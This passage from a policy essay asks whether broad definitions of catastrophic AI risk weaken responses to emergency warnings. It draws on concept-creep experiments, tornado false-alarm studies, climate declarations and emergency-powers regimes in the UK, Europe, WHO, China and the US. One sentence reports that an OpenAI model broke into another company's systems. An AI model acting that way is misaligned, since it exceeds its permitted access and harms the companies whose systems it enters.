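Cato answers that nothing in its proposal would stop a governor from acting in the first hours. This is true of the vote, the expiry date and the renewals, which all come later. It is less clearly true of the independent findings, which must come before the declaration. A technical body could produce those findings within hours only if it already had staff on call and access to the company's systems.

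A better answer is to give an ordinary regulator a few fast powers, as in aviation. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with an order that took effect immediately, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in all. The order remained in force for about twenty months. Like an emergency measure, it was fast and skipped the usual consultation, but it applied to one type of aircraft and came from an agency that already knew a lot about that aircraft. Nobody had to persuade the public that flying in general was a catastrophe before the FAA could act.

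If the rules include such a power, people who want to govern AI risk without emergency framing disagree much less with supporters of a narrow definition. Both would let someone stop a particular model within hours, but they would still disagree about whether that person should be a specialist regulator or a politician who has declared an emergency.

The example has limits. Several other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did, so an agency that has the power to act fast may not use it promptly. The FAA also had decades of experience certifying aircraft, and no American agency has comparable experience with AI. Until one does, a temporary emergency power may be the only quick way to respond to an attack, even if a good regulator would eventually make that power unnecessary.

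### When precaution never ends

Another objection is that permanent risk management may be harsher than it sounds. *Governing terrorism through risk* (Aradau and van Munster, 2007) examines how governments tried to prevent terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The case for governing AI risk without emergency framing begins with insurance, an older and milder way of handling risk. In industrial France, accidents at work raised bitter arguments about exploitation and blame. Insurance covered accidents as a normal part of work and paid the injured regardless of fault. This approach accepts that some harm will happen and compensates for it. It would suit many of the job losses AI might cause, and wage insurance is a version of it.

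Insurance normally relies on knowing roughly how often the harm occurs and on being able to repair it. After 2001, governments thought that neither was true of terrorism. Aradau and van Munster argue that they turned to what the authors call precautionary risk, which combines four ideas:

- No level of risk is acceptable.
- Governments should plan for the worst case.
- Suspects have to show that they are harmless.
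- Because the damage could be irreversible, governments shouldn't wait for proof.

These ideas led governments to watch everyone, since profiling is of little use if a terrorist could be anyone. Governments also needed less evidence to suspect someone. Aradau and van Munster mention terrorism suspects in London's Belmarsh prison, for whom it hardly mattered whether the evidence was a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels or something more substantial.

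AI policy could follow the same steps. A company can't tell which of its users wants to make a pathogen, so it scans all their conversations and keeps the records in case investigators need them. Then a government asks for access, since missing the one dangerous user would be unforgivable. Each step is fairly easy to defend, and none has an expiry date. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse, but a monitoring rule would continue until someone repealed it.

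But the evidence from terrorism is mixed. Guantanamo Bay and indefinite detention were exceptional measures, so they count against emergency framing at least as much as against risk management. Aradau and van Munster say that urgent decisions and bureaucratic routine coexisted. They also interpret policies and official statements rather than measuring whether people felt less secure or changed their behavior.

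Who has to prove they are harmless matters a great deal. A prisoner who must do so may needlessly lose years of freedom, whereas a company that must prove the safety of a product it chose to build may lose some sales. Drug companies have worked under this requirement for decades. The objection to requiring such proof is therefore strong against monitoring millions of users but rather weak against testing models before release.

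Hobson and Corry also fear permanent precaution, even though Corry had earlier defended riskification as separate from emergency politics. They warn that combining the two could produce a "total risk-security" that reaches everywhere. Their main example is Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the idea that some future invention might let almost anyone destroy civilisation. Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance as a way to prevent this. A government that tries to remove every condition under which a catastrophe could occur has no obvious point at which to stop.

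How far such a government would go depends partly on its definition of catastrophe. The conditions for an AI-assisted pathogen are fairly few, and most involve laboratories, DNA suppliers and a small number of powerful models. The Delphi guide also counted as a catastrophe a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust, whose conditions include much of what people say to one another online. A regulator who took precautions against it would have to monitor a great deal of everyday speech. In ordinary politics, a legislature could decide that free speech was worth some of the risk.

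## Whether a wider category weakens the response to warnings

A regulator who monitored everyday speech for signs that truth was breaking down would probably raise many alarms. According to the dilution argument, people would then take less notice when the same regulator warned them about a pathogen. This is a prediction about behaviour, and it could be false. If the argument is right, people who have learned to use "catastrophe" for a much wider range of harms will do less than others who hear the same warning about the same danger.

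Most of the relevant research provides only indirect evidence about AI emergencies. Psychologists have studied how people judge harm when a word such as "bullying" covers milder cases, and disaster researchers have studied responses to false tornado warnings. Experiments on AI have mostly measured worry, which is different from support for shutting a model down.

### What happens when words for harm widen

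Psychologists call the gradual widening of such words "concept creep". In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) argued that psychology had stretched terms such as abuse, trauma and addiction in two directions. A term creeps horizontally when people apply it to a new kind of thing, as when "bullying" spread from schools to workplaces. It creeps vertically when people apply it to less extreme cases, as when "bullying" came to include acts that weren't repeated. Adding mass unemployment to a definition of AI catastrophe would be horizontal creep, and lowering the threshold from a thousand deaths to fifty would be vertical creep.

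A category can widen without anyone amending its definition. Baes, Vylomova and colleagues, in *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology*, analysed 825,628 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2017 and found that psychologists had come to use "trauma" in less severe contexts. This may be connected with the increase in their use of the word.

*Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) tested whether widening the definition of a harm affects how seriously people take it. In five studies with 1,819 Americans, some participants learned about severe examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment, others about marginal examples, and others about a mixture. In every study, participants who learned about marginal examples thought the harm was less serious than those who learned about severe ones did.

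This result is the closest thing to experimental support for the dilution argument, but part of it reflects a reasonable inference. Someone who hears that "bullying" includes sarcastic emails should think the typical case is less serious than someone who has heard only about broken ribs would.

Dilution would be more worrying if mild examples lowered people's ratings of the severe ones beside them. If people rate severe examples at 9 out of 10 and mild ones at 5, averaging would lead them to rate an even mixture at about 7. Dakin and colleagues predicted a larger drop, to below 7 in this example, but their studies didn't consistently support that prediction.

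Even simple averaging could matter if an official warned of "catastrophic AI risk" without giving details. But Dakin and colleagues asked how serious a concept seemed, and didn't test how people would respond to a specific warning.

Their marginal examples also correspond to vertical creep, the extension of a concept to less severe cases. The financial ruin of ten million workers isn't a marginal case, so the finding is stronger evidence against setting a low threshold than against counting more kinds of harm. On this evidence, California's threshold of fifty casualties might do more to make "catastrophic" sound ordinary than adding mass impoverishment would.

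In *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, the philosopher Kitsik (2025) doubts that wide categories confuse people much. Spanish speakers use the same word, *dedos*, for fingers and toes without mixing them up. She thinks people argue about categories because categories direct attention and money, sometimes through emotion and sometimes through a commitment. For example, a university that has promised to deal with sexual harassment comes under pressure to deal with whatever people start calling by that name.

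An AI security office that had promised to prevent catastrophes would be in the same position. If a legislature added 21 risks to its original three without adding staff, the analysts who had been looking for pathogen attacks would have less time to do so and might miss one that the public would have taken seriously. Kitsik makes a philosophical argument and does not test it, but this form of dilution seems at least as plausible as the one about public belief, and a bigger budget could fix it.

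### Why people widen a category when real cases are rare

The best-known experiments on widening concepts are about what causes the widening. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 22 Harvard students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier classified as not blue.

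The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned people that blue dots would become rarer, when they paid people to stay consistent, and when they made the change suddenly. It also appeared in more complicated judgements. As threatening faces became rare in a series of 800, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rare in a series of 240, people acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

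Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues adapted the design in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (2024), where 138 students classified 240 statements about behaviour as part of a mental illness or not. They found a small effect in the same direction, but their study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and they say the finding should be replicated in larger samples.

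This evidence shows that people widen a category when clear cases become scarce, but not that a wide category weakens their response. For supporters of a narrow definition, the widening may be a worse problem than a weakened response. An office that looked for AI-assisted attacks might see none for years, and its staff could gradually start to treat clumsy chemistry questions as attempted attacks, even if the statute stayed the same.

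An experiment with coloured dots gives a small reason to doubt that mild alarms weaken the response to severe ones. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. By analogy, a run of severe alarms might make a borderline alarm look mild, and a run of mild alarms might make a severe one stand out. Coloured dots are limited evidence about alarms, but a mild alarm could plausibly either weaken or strengthen the response to the next one.

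Feedback on mistakes also affects whether people widen a category. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the task online and analysed the answers of 51 people. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people without feedback called more dots blue, as before, but people who were told after each dot whether they had been right called fewer dots blue.

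Officials who suspend AI models will often get no such feedback. If no attack follows, they may never know whether they prevented one. Practice on old cases with known outcomes might help. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people who began with feedback didn't widen the category after the feedback stopped.

### Whether one kind of AI warning crowds out another

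Critics of existential-risk campaigns argue that talk of extinction crowds out concern about the harms AI causes now. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that speculation in this literature makes it harder to regulate those harms. If the same is true of public debate, hearing a lot about extinction should make people worry less about bias and job losses.

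Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

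The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

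These results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide among different dangers. But the dilution argument depends on the reverse effect, that hearing about job losses makes people respond less to a warning of mass death. Hoes and Gilardi mainly analyzed the effects of existential headlines, and no group read both kinds of headline. They also ran the experiments in the first half of 2024, two years before an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems, so people's starting beliefs may be different now.

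Some evidence suggests that a broader message gets more attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They report that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost work, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If so, a campaign that leaves those harms out may have a smaller audience, and so less attention to lose by broadening its message.

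Concern about AI is still a poor measure of support for emergency action. A parent who is alarmed about chatbots and mental health might want age limits and have no opinion on whether the Commerce Secretary should be able to skip a hearing. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI policies in their second experiment, but their article reports the results for perceived risk. Researchers would have to ask people about a shutdown to learn whether a broad message makes them more willing to accept one.

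### How people respond to false tornado warnings

One advantage of studying disasters is that researchers can observe what people do. Forecasters have long worried about a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms lead people to ignore real ones. The US National Weather Service therefore tracks the share of its tornado warnings that prove false, as well as the tornadoes it misses (Trainor, 2015).

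Between 1986 and 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a higher share of tornado warnings were false alarms. Holding other factors constant, an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Areas with many false alarms could differ in some way that the analysis didn't account for, but the pattern held across several ways of drawing the areas and choosing the years.

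Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither the actual share of false alarms in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether that person took protective action. Respondents had little idea how many warnings were false, and generally thought warnings more accurate than they were. Those who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely are both better prepared and quicker to notice when nothing happens.

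The surveys covered 4,162 people, so a tiny sample alone doesn't explain the null result. But people may overstate how reliably they take shelter, and the surveys can't include anyone who ignored a warning and died. The casualty figures are more persuasive evidence on whether false alarms do harm, though the surveys help narrow down how that harm could come about, because they make it seem unlikely that residents keep track of false alarms.

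Tornado warnings also cover a narrow category, a single well-understood danger that meteorologists can watch on radar. *Cry Wolf Effect?* still gives a national average false alarm rate of 75%. So a narrow definition doesn't guarantee reliable warnings, and people can keep responding to warnings despite a false alarm rate that high.

A closer parallel to a broad definition would be a single alert system that carried warnings about very different things. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that in 2021, subscribers to an alert system in Texas received three messages about Chucky, a fictional killer doll. It would be useful to know whether they took the next flood warning less seriously.

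False alarms could be more or less damaging with AI shutdowns than with tornado warnings. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes a family an hour in the basement, but suspending a widely used model could badly disrupt hospitals and businesses, so people might lose patience sooner. On the other hand, an official would order few shutdowns, and the companies and judges involved would study the evidence for each one, so they wouldn't have to rely on their impression of how often officials had been right.

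### How breadth affects the share of true alarms

Simple arithmetic can help distinguish a broad category from an unreliable one. A hypothetical government watches for three kinds of AI emergency and assesses each once a year. Each kind has a 1% chance of happening in a given year. For each kind, the government detects 90% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 2% of the years without one.

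Over a thousand years, any one of these categories would produce ten real emergencies, and the government would detect nine. There would also be about twenty false alarms in the other 990 years. About 31% of the alarms (9 of 29) would therefore be true, which is slightly better than the record for tornado warnings.

Suppose the government adds 21 more categories, to reach the 24 that the Delphi survey covered. The table shows the results if the new categories are as common and as easy to detect as the old ones, and if they aren't. "Rarer" means a 0.2% yearly chance, and "poorly measured" means a 50% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

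| Categories | Alarms per year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| The original three | 0.09 | 31% |
| Plus 21 equally common and well measured | 0.69 | 31% |
| Plus 21 rarer, but well measured | 0.54 | 12% |
| Plus 21 equally common, but poorly measured | 1.23 | 11% |
| Plus 21 rarer and poorly measured | 1.16 | 4% |

Widening the category does not by itself change the share of alarms that are true, even though the government in the second row raises an alarm about every seventeen months instead of every twelve years. Poor measurement cuts that share to about a third of what it was. Rarity lowers it nearly as much, because rare emergencies leave more uneventful years in which to raise a false alarm. With both together, about 24 alarms in 25 are false, a far worse record than forecasters have with tornadoes.

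People might still tire of frequent alarms even if the alarms were reliable. The tornado surveys are mildly reassuring, since people in counties with more warnings were no less likely to take protective action. But they are little help in predicting how people would respond if alarms went from one in twelve years to one every seventeen months.

The 4% also applies only when people hear that there is an AI emergency but not which kind. An alarm about one of the original three dangers is still true 31% of the time, whatever else the government monitors. If officials always name the danger, and the public learns that pathogen warnings have a better record than warnings about the breakdown of truth, most of the damage from the wider category disappears. Officials lose this benefit if they announce a "catastrophic AI risk" and keep the details secret.

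A legislature that wanted reliable warnings would therefore choose which dangers to include partly by how well they can be detected. Its list might differ from the narrow one in current American bills, which includes loss of control, a danger much harder to measure than unemployment.

### What followed climate emergency declarations

Governments have already called a slow, broad danger an emergency. Darebin, a council in Melbourne, declared a climate emergency in December 2016. Campaigners now count more than 2,300 jurisdictions in about 40 countries that have done the same, including national parliaments and many town councils.

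Few of these declarations led to emergency measures in the legal sense. Britain's House of Commons declared a climate emergency in May 2019, in a motion with no legal force. The following month the government legislated for net zero emissions by 2050. This was a major step, but ministers had asked for the advice behind it in October 2018, and they passed the law by ordinary procedure. Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline the next day.

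Calling a slow harm an emergency may not quickly make people less willing to respond to the next one. More than 200 British councils had declared a climate emergency by March 2020, when the government told everyone to stay at home because of COVID-19, and most people still did.

The public response to the pandemic is only weak evidence against the idea that declaring climate emergencies weakens the response to later warnings. People could see the pandemic in the hospitals, and many had probably never noticed their council's climate emergency motion. The evidence also doesn't compare places that had declared a climate emergency with similar places that hadn't. It fits the idea that people respond to a disaster they can see, whatever warnings came before, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a danger that only experts could see.

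The declarations do suggest that the word "emergency" can also lose its force when officials declare one and then carry on as usual, because people learn that a declaration requires nothing of them. This could happen with a narrow category too, if a government kept announcing that AI might help terrorists and never acted. A statute could prevent some of this by letting officials declare an AI emergency only when they order a specific measure at the same time.

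### An experiment on AI warnings

Researchers could test the dilution argument for AI fairly directly. They might recruit 6,000 adults and send them short news reports for a month from an imaginary country with an AI emergency law. The reports would vary three things independently:

- The law might cover only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, or add severe economic and social harms, or add much milder ones.
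- Either 30% or 5% of the government's earlier alarms would have turned out to be true.
- The last warning might mention only a "catastrophic AI risk", or might explain that a model had helped someone make a pathogen.

All participants would receive the same number of alarms and face the same danger behind the last warning. They would then say whether they supported suspending the model for 45 days without a hearing. To measure behaviour as well as opinion, the researchers could give everyone a chatbot to use during the month, pay them a little for each task they completed with it, and record who stopped using it after the warning.

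With 2,000 people for each version of the law, the experiment would usually detect a difference of five percentage points in support. If support fell under both broader laws, even among people who had seen equally reliable alarms, that would support the dilution argument's claim that breadth itself weakens the response. If it fell only where the law covered milder harms, the problem would be a low threshold. If it fell only where most earlier alarms had been false, a legislature could widen the definition and focus on better detection. And if the effect vanished once the warning mentioned the pathogen, officials could avoid most of the problem by naming the specific danger.

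A second sample should consist of judges, legislative staff and engineers at AI companies, since a shutdown order depends more on them than on the public. Their response to warnings may weaken less than the public's because they read the evidence, or more because they would see every alarm. A month of fictional news can't reproduce the effect of ten years of real warnings, so finding no weakening would be less informative than finding a clear effect.

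## How other emergency regimes handle broad categories of harm

Legislatures have written emergency laws for more than a century, and many of those laws cover far more kinds of harm than California's definition of catastrophic risk does. If broader definitions lead officials to declare more emergencies, the effect should be visible in how they have used these laws.

### A very wide definition that ministers have never used

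The UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes death, homelessness, damage to property and disruption to supplies of money, food or energy. The Act's rules on local planning use the same list, and the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004) treat that list as complete and seriousness as a separate requirement.

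Most of the AI cases described earlier would fit this list. The pathogen attack and the hospital deaths involve loss of life, and the failure of a payment network disrupts a supply of money. The list includes homelessness but not lost wages, so job losses might qualify if they made enough people homeless.

The definition alone doesn't allow ministers to act. They must also be satisfied on three points, which the government calls the "triple lock":

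- An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
- New rules are necessary to deal with it, and the need for them is urgent.
- The rules are appropriate and in proportion to the emergency.

Job losses spread over five years would probably fail the second test, because Parliament would have plenty of time to pass an ordinary law.

Parliament also controls how long the regulations last. They lapse seven days after ministers present them unless both Houses approve, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can then make new ones, but both Houses have to approve those too. If Parliament is on a long break when ministers make the regulations, it must meet within five days.

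Emergency regulations under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating property, banning travel and suspending other laws. They can't conscript people, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act, but the main safeguards against abuse are the Act's conditions for using these powers and oversight by Parliament.

Ministers have never used these powers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026). An earlier Cabinet Office review (2022) called the conditions for using them "deliberately stringent". Official guidance also reserves the Act for a "catastrophic emergency", the highest of its levels, and only as a last resort, according to the Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*. The government has thus kept a wide range of harms in the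 statute while using guidance to set a high severity threshold.

The Act's record suggests that a broad definition can coexist with restraint, but the safeguards of 2004 can't be the whole reason that ministers haven't used it. The Act replaced the Emergency Powers Act of 1920, which covered a much narrower range of harms, mainly disruption to food, water, fuel, light and transport. Governments used the older law 12 times, most recently in 1974 (Bennett School, 2020), then left it unused for thirty years, although it had no triple lock. Another reason is that ministers now turn first to specialised emergency laws for particular problems, such as interruptions to energy or water supplies.

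The Act's record looks worse after COVID-19, when the government chose not to use it. Moosavian, Walker and Blick (2021), in *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, argue that the Act was the law best designed for the pandemic and that the government avoided it for bad reasons. Parliament instead passed the Coronavirus Act in seven days, after brief and poorly attended debates. The new law was to last two years, with a vote every six months in the Commons but none in the Lords. Ministers imposed most restrictions under a separate public health law from 1984. A House of Lords committee found that the most far-reaching new laws often took effect without Parliament's prior approval.

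Some experts think ministers were right not to use the 2004 Act. A commission convened by the Bingham Centre, a legal research institute, rejected the idea that it would generally suit public health emergencies. Under the Act, restrictions lasting months would have needed new regulations every 30 days. The official COVID-19 inquiry has recommended that the government consider using the Act as a stopgap until Parliament can pass more specific legislation.

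Strict conditions in one law do little to restrain officials who can get the same result under a law with looser conditions. The fact that the Act has gone unused is therefore weak evidence that its conditions work.

### Emergencies that threaten the life of a nation

The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, lists almost no harms. Article 15 lets a government suspend (or "derogate" from) some of its human rights obligations during a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, and some rights, such as freedom from torture, always apply.

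In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights interpreted the phrase "public emergency threatening the life of the nation" in the case of a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army whom Ireland had detained without trial for five months. According to the Court's *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the phrase means an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. The Court accepted that Ireland faced such a crisis.

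The Greek case of 1969 made the test more demanding. A group of colonels had seized power in Greece two years earlier and claimed to be averting a communist takeover. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time examined cases before the Court did, held that a danger must be actual or imminent, and so exceptional that normal measures are plainly inadequate. It found that the colonels faced no such emergency. In 2021 the Court rejected Armenia's claim that demonstrations after an election had threatened the life of the nation.

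Almost any kind of AI disaster could pass these tests if it was bad enough. A slow fall in wages would fail them, because normal measures such as taxes and benefits could deal with it.

Article 15's wording sets a far higher threshold than the fifty casualties in American AI bills, but it hasn't kept emergencies short. Wallace (2020), in *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, counted 45 derogations up to September 2020, which lasted 1,437 days (about four years) on average. A few very long ones probably raise that average, since Britain's first derogation over Northern Ireland lasted more than thirty years. Wallace argues that governments misuse Article 15 for entrenched problems and often keep the emergency measures afterwards as ordinary law.

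The Court has made this easier by generally deferring to governments on whether an emergency exists and by never requiring that an emergency be temporary. A demanding definition of harm won't restrain a government that mostly decides for itself whether the definition is met and when to end its emergency measures.

Governments have also used Article 15 for fewer kinds of harm than its wording allows. Before 2020, almost every derogation concerned terrorism, war or another security problem, except one by Georgia over bird flu in 2006. Ten countries derogated over COVID-19, while many others imposed similar restrictions without derogating. Greene (2020) warned that restrictions without derogation could make exceptional powers seem normal, because a derogation marks the measures as exceptional. As with Britain's 2004 Act, governments may take emergency measures without a formal emergency.

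### Alarms with more than one level

Emergency declarations by the World Health Organization (WHO) work mainly as warnings, so their history is also relevant to the dilution argument. Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's director-general can declare an international health emergency over an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the international spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated response. There is no minimum number of deaths. Directors-general made eight such declarations between 2009 and 2024, for diseases including Zika, Ebola and mpox. Their recommendations to governments expire after three months unless the director-general renews them, but the polio emergency, declared in 2014, was still in force more than ten years later.

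WHO's director-general declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. Many governments did little until 11 March, when he called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that, as Think Global Health points out, the regulations didn't define. The January declaration was the sixth in eleven years, so governments may have learned to take declarations less seriously, as the dilution argument predicts. But countries outside China had confirmed only about a hundred cases by the end of January, so governments might have waited whatever WHO called the outbreak.

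WHO's member states responded by adding a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". They adopted the change on 1 June 2024 (German Federal Ministry of Health, *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*), and it took effect on 19 September 2025 (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). *New Definition of Pandemic Emergency*, a summary for exam candidates from Rau's IAS, lists the elements of a pandemic emergency: a communicable disease must spread widely, overload health systems, cause significant social and economic disruption, and require rapid international action. Under the regulations, a high risk of these effects is also enough, so WHO can act before hospitals fill up.

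This definition is narrower because it requires economic harm in addition to its other conditions. In the Delphi survey's guide, by contrast, a financial loss of $100 billion was catastrophic by itself. A legislature that adds economic harm to a definition will therefore cover more events only if it connects the new condition with "or" instead of "and".

*New Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Munoz Tellez, 2025) notes that the amendments give WHO no new powers. The higher alert level can therefore help only if governments respond more strongly to a stronger warning, and it is too new for anyone to know whether they will.

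China uses more levels and has begun to apply them to AI. Its Emergency Response Law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health and public security, and sorts most incidents into four levels of severity. The level helps determine which tier of government takes charge. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the law also divides emergency work into four phases, from prevention to recovery. A national plan of February 2025 listed AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers to monitor and prevent.

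In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into four severity levels and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering. They recommend that companies automatically monitor what people type into a model and what it produces.

Suppose a chatbot gives a few hundred people harmful medical advice, and the next month another model helps someone attack a power grid. If the law has a single threshold, an official must decide whether the first incident is an emergency. A graded system lets the official record it at the lowest level and save the highest for the attack. People who hear about both incidents can then tell which is more serious, which should reduce the risk of dilution even though the system covers many kinds of harm.

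But grading doesn't stop officials from taking drastic measures. In January 2020, Chinese authorities closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, without declaring the state of emergency that China's constitution provides for. A broad system for AI incidents could also give officials another reason to suppress speech they dislike. Zhang and colleagues write that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes, and a public chatbot must uphold "core socialist values" to pass its assessment. Zhang and colleagues describe the guidelines but don't report how companies or officials have applied them.

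### An emergency power for economic harm alone

The United States has had an emergency power for economic harm since 1932, though people who want to keep emergency measures exceptional often want to exclude such harm. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the central bank lend beyond its usual borrowers in "unusual and exigent circumstances", even if nobody is in physical danger. A financial panic can ruin sound companies within days, so the harm can be as urgent as the damage from a flood.

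Congress has attached several other conditions, some of which it added in 2010:

- At least five members of the Federal Reserve's board must normally vote for the lending.
- The Treasury secretary must approve the programme.
- Borrowers must be unable to get adequate credit elsewhere, and they can't be insolvent.
- The programme must be open to many borrowers, so it can't exist to rescue one company.
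- The board must report to Congress within seven days.

The Federal Reserve made a small number of these loans in the 1930s and then none until 2008, when it rescued the insurer AIG, among others. Those rescues were unpopular and led Congress to tighten the rules. The Federal Reserve has used the power since, in the 2020 pandemic and after several banks failed in 2023, so the stricter rules haven't made it useless.

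The power is also limited to lending. The Federal Reserve cannot use it to close a company or seize its property, but a mistaken decision could still cost taxpayers a great deal and encourage reckless borrowing.

A legislature could treat AI's economic effects in the same way. If AI systems put a million people out of work in a month, an official might have the power to start emergency payments at once but not to shut down a model. The law would then recognise the harm as an emergency without making shutdown orders easier to justify.

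### Emergencies that the president declares and renews

Two American laws from the 1970s have much looser triggers. One of them, the National Emergencies Act, doesn't define an emergency. The president declares one, and it lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but the president can veto the attempt, so in practice two-thirds of both chambers have to agree.

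A national emergency declaration gives the US president access to powers in other laws, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The president can use IEEPA against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad and endangers national security, foreign policy or the economy. The law doesn't require the president to show that Congress would be too slow to act.

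The annual deadline has clearly not made US national emergencies temporary. About fifty were in force in 2025, and those that rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) typically last for close to a decade. The oldest began with the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979. Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals, and few Americans notice them, so the figures can make the situation sound worse than it is.

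In 2025 President Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) quotes his description of the deficits as "large and persistent", which does not obviously fit IEEPA's requirement that a threat be unusual.

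The Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The law allows a president to "regulate" imports, and six of the nine justices concluded that this doesn't include taxing them. The Court didn't decide whether a trade deficit can be an unusual and extraordinary threat, so the president could still try to use the same emergency to justify a measure that IEEPA does list, such as blocking imports.

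A lower court, the Court of International Trade, had looked more closely at whether the measures addressed the threat. In May 2025 it held that the drug-related tariffs were unlawful, partly because they didn't deal with the drug trade directly. In an AI case, a court might similarly ask whether suspending a particular model would address the harm an official had described.

Both sets of tariffs stayed in effect for most of a year or longer while the courts considered them. The ruling invalidated tariffs that had brought in more than $130 billion, and the administration imposed replacements under another law within hours, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, caps tariffs at 15% and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. Like Britain's ministers in 2020, the president had another legal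 power he could use, but it had tighter limits than the one he had used first.

### What two states changed after the pandemic

Michigan had two emergency laws when the pandemic began. One, from 1976, required the legislature's approval to extend an emergency beyond 28 days. The other, from 1945, covered any "great public crisis", disaster or catastrophe, and set no time limit. When the legislature refused to extend the emergency in spring 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on the 1945 law.

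The state's supreme court struck down that law in October 2020. The majority objected that the law gave the governor sweeping powers for an unlimited time, with little guidance beyond a requirement that her orders be reasonable and necessary. Within days, the state health department issued similar orders on masks and gatherings under yet another law.

The Cato Institute reports that Pennsylvania voters approved a constitutional amendment in 2021 that ends a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Before the amendment, the governor could renew a declaration every 90 days without anyone's approval.

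One of the declarations that the amendment ended covered a harm that had built up over decades. In January 2018 Governor Tom Wolf declared the opioid epidemic a disaster emergency, at a time when overdoses were killing thousands of people in the state every year. He kept renewing the declaration for more than three and a half years, until the legislature declined to extend it in August 2021.

This is probably the closest American parallel to an emergency over AI's effects on jobs or mental health. Wolf mostly used the declaration to coordinate agencies, share data and make treatment easier to get, which is hard to call an abuse. But ordinary laws could have authorized most of this, and three years was enough time to pass them.

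### Which safeguards go with restraint

The table compares the regimes. Pennsylvania appears twice because the rules changed while the range of harms stayed much the same.

| Regime | Harms covered | Other main tests | Who can prolong it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 2004 Act | A long list, including human welfare | Urgency, necessity, proportion | Ministers, with approval from both Houses, every 30 days | Never |
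| Article 15 | Anything that threatens the life of the nation | Measures strictly required | The government, under light court review | 45 times by September 2020, for about four years on average |
| WHO health emergency | Health risks that could spread between countries | May need a coordinated response | The director-general, every three months | Eight declarations from 2009 to 2024 |
| China's Emergency Response Law | Most kinds of disaster, and now AI incidents through guidelines | Four levels of severity | Officials, until they judge the danger over | Regular for disasters, unclear for AI |
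| Section 13(3) | Financial distress | No other adequate credit, Treasury approval | The Federal Reserve's board | The 1930s, 2008, 2020 and 2023 |
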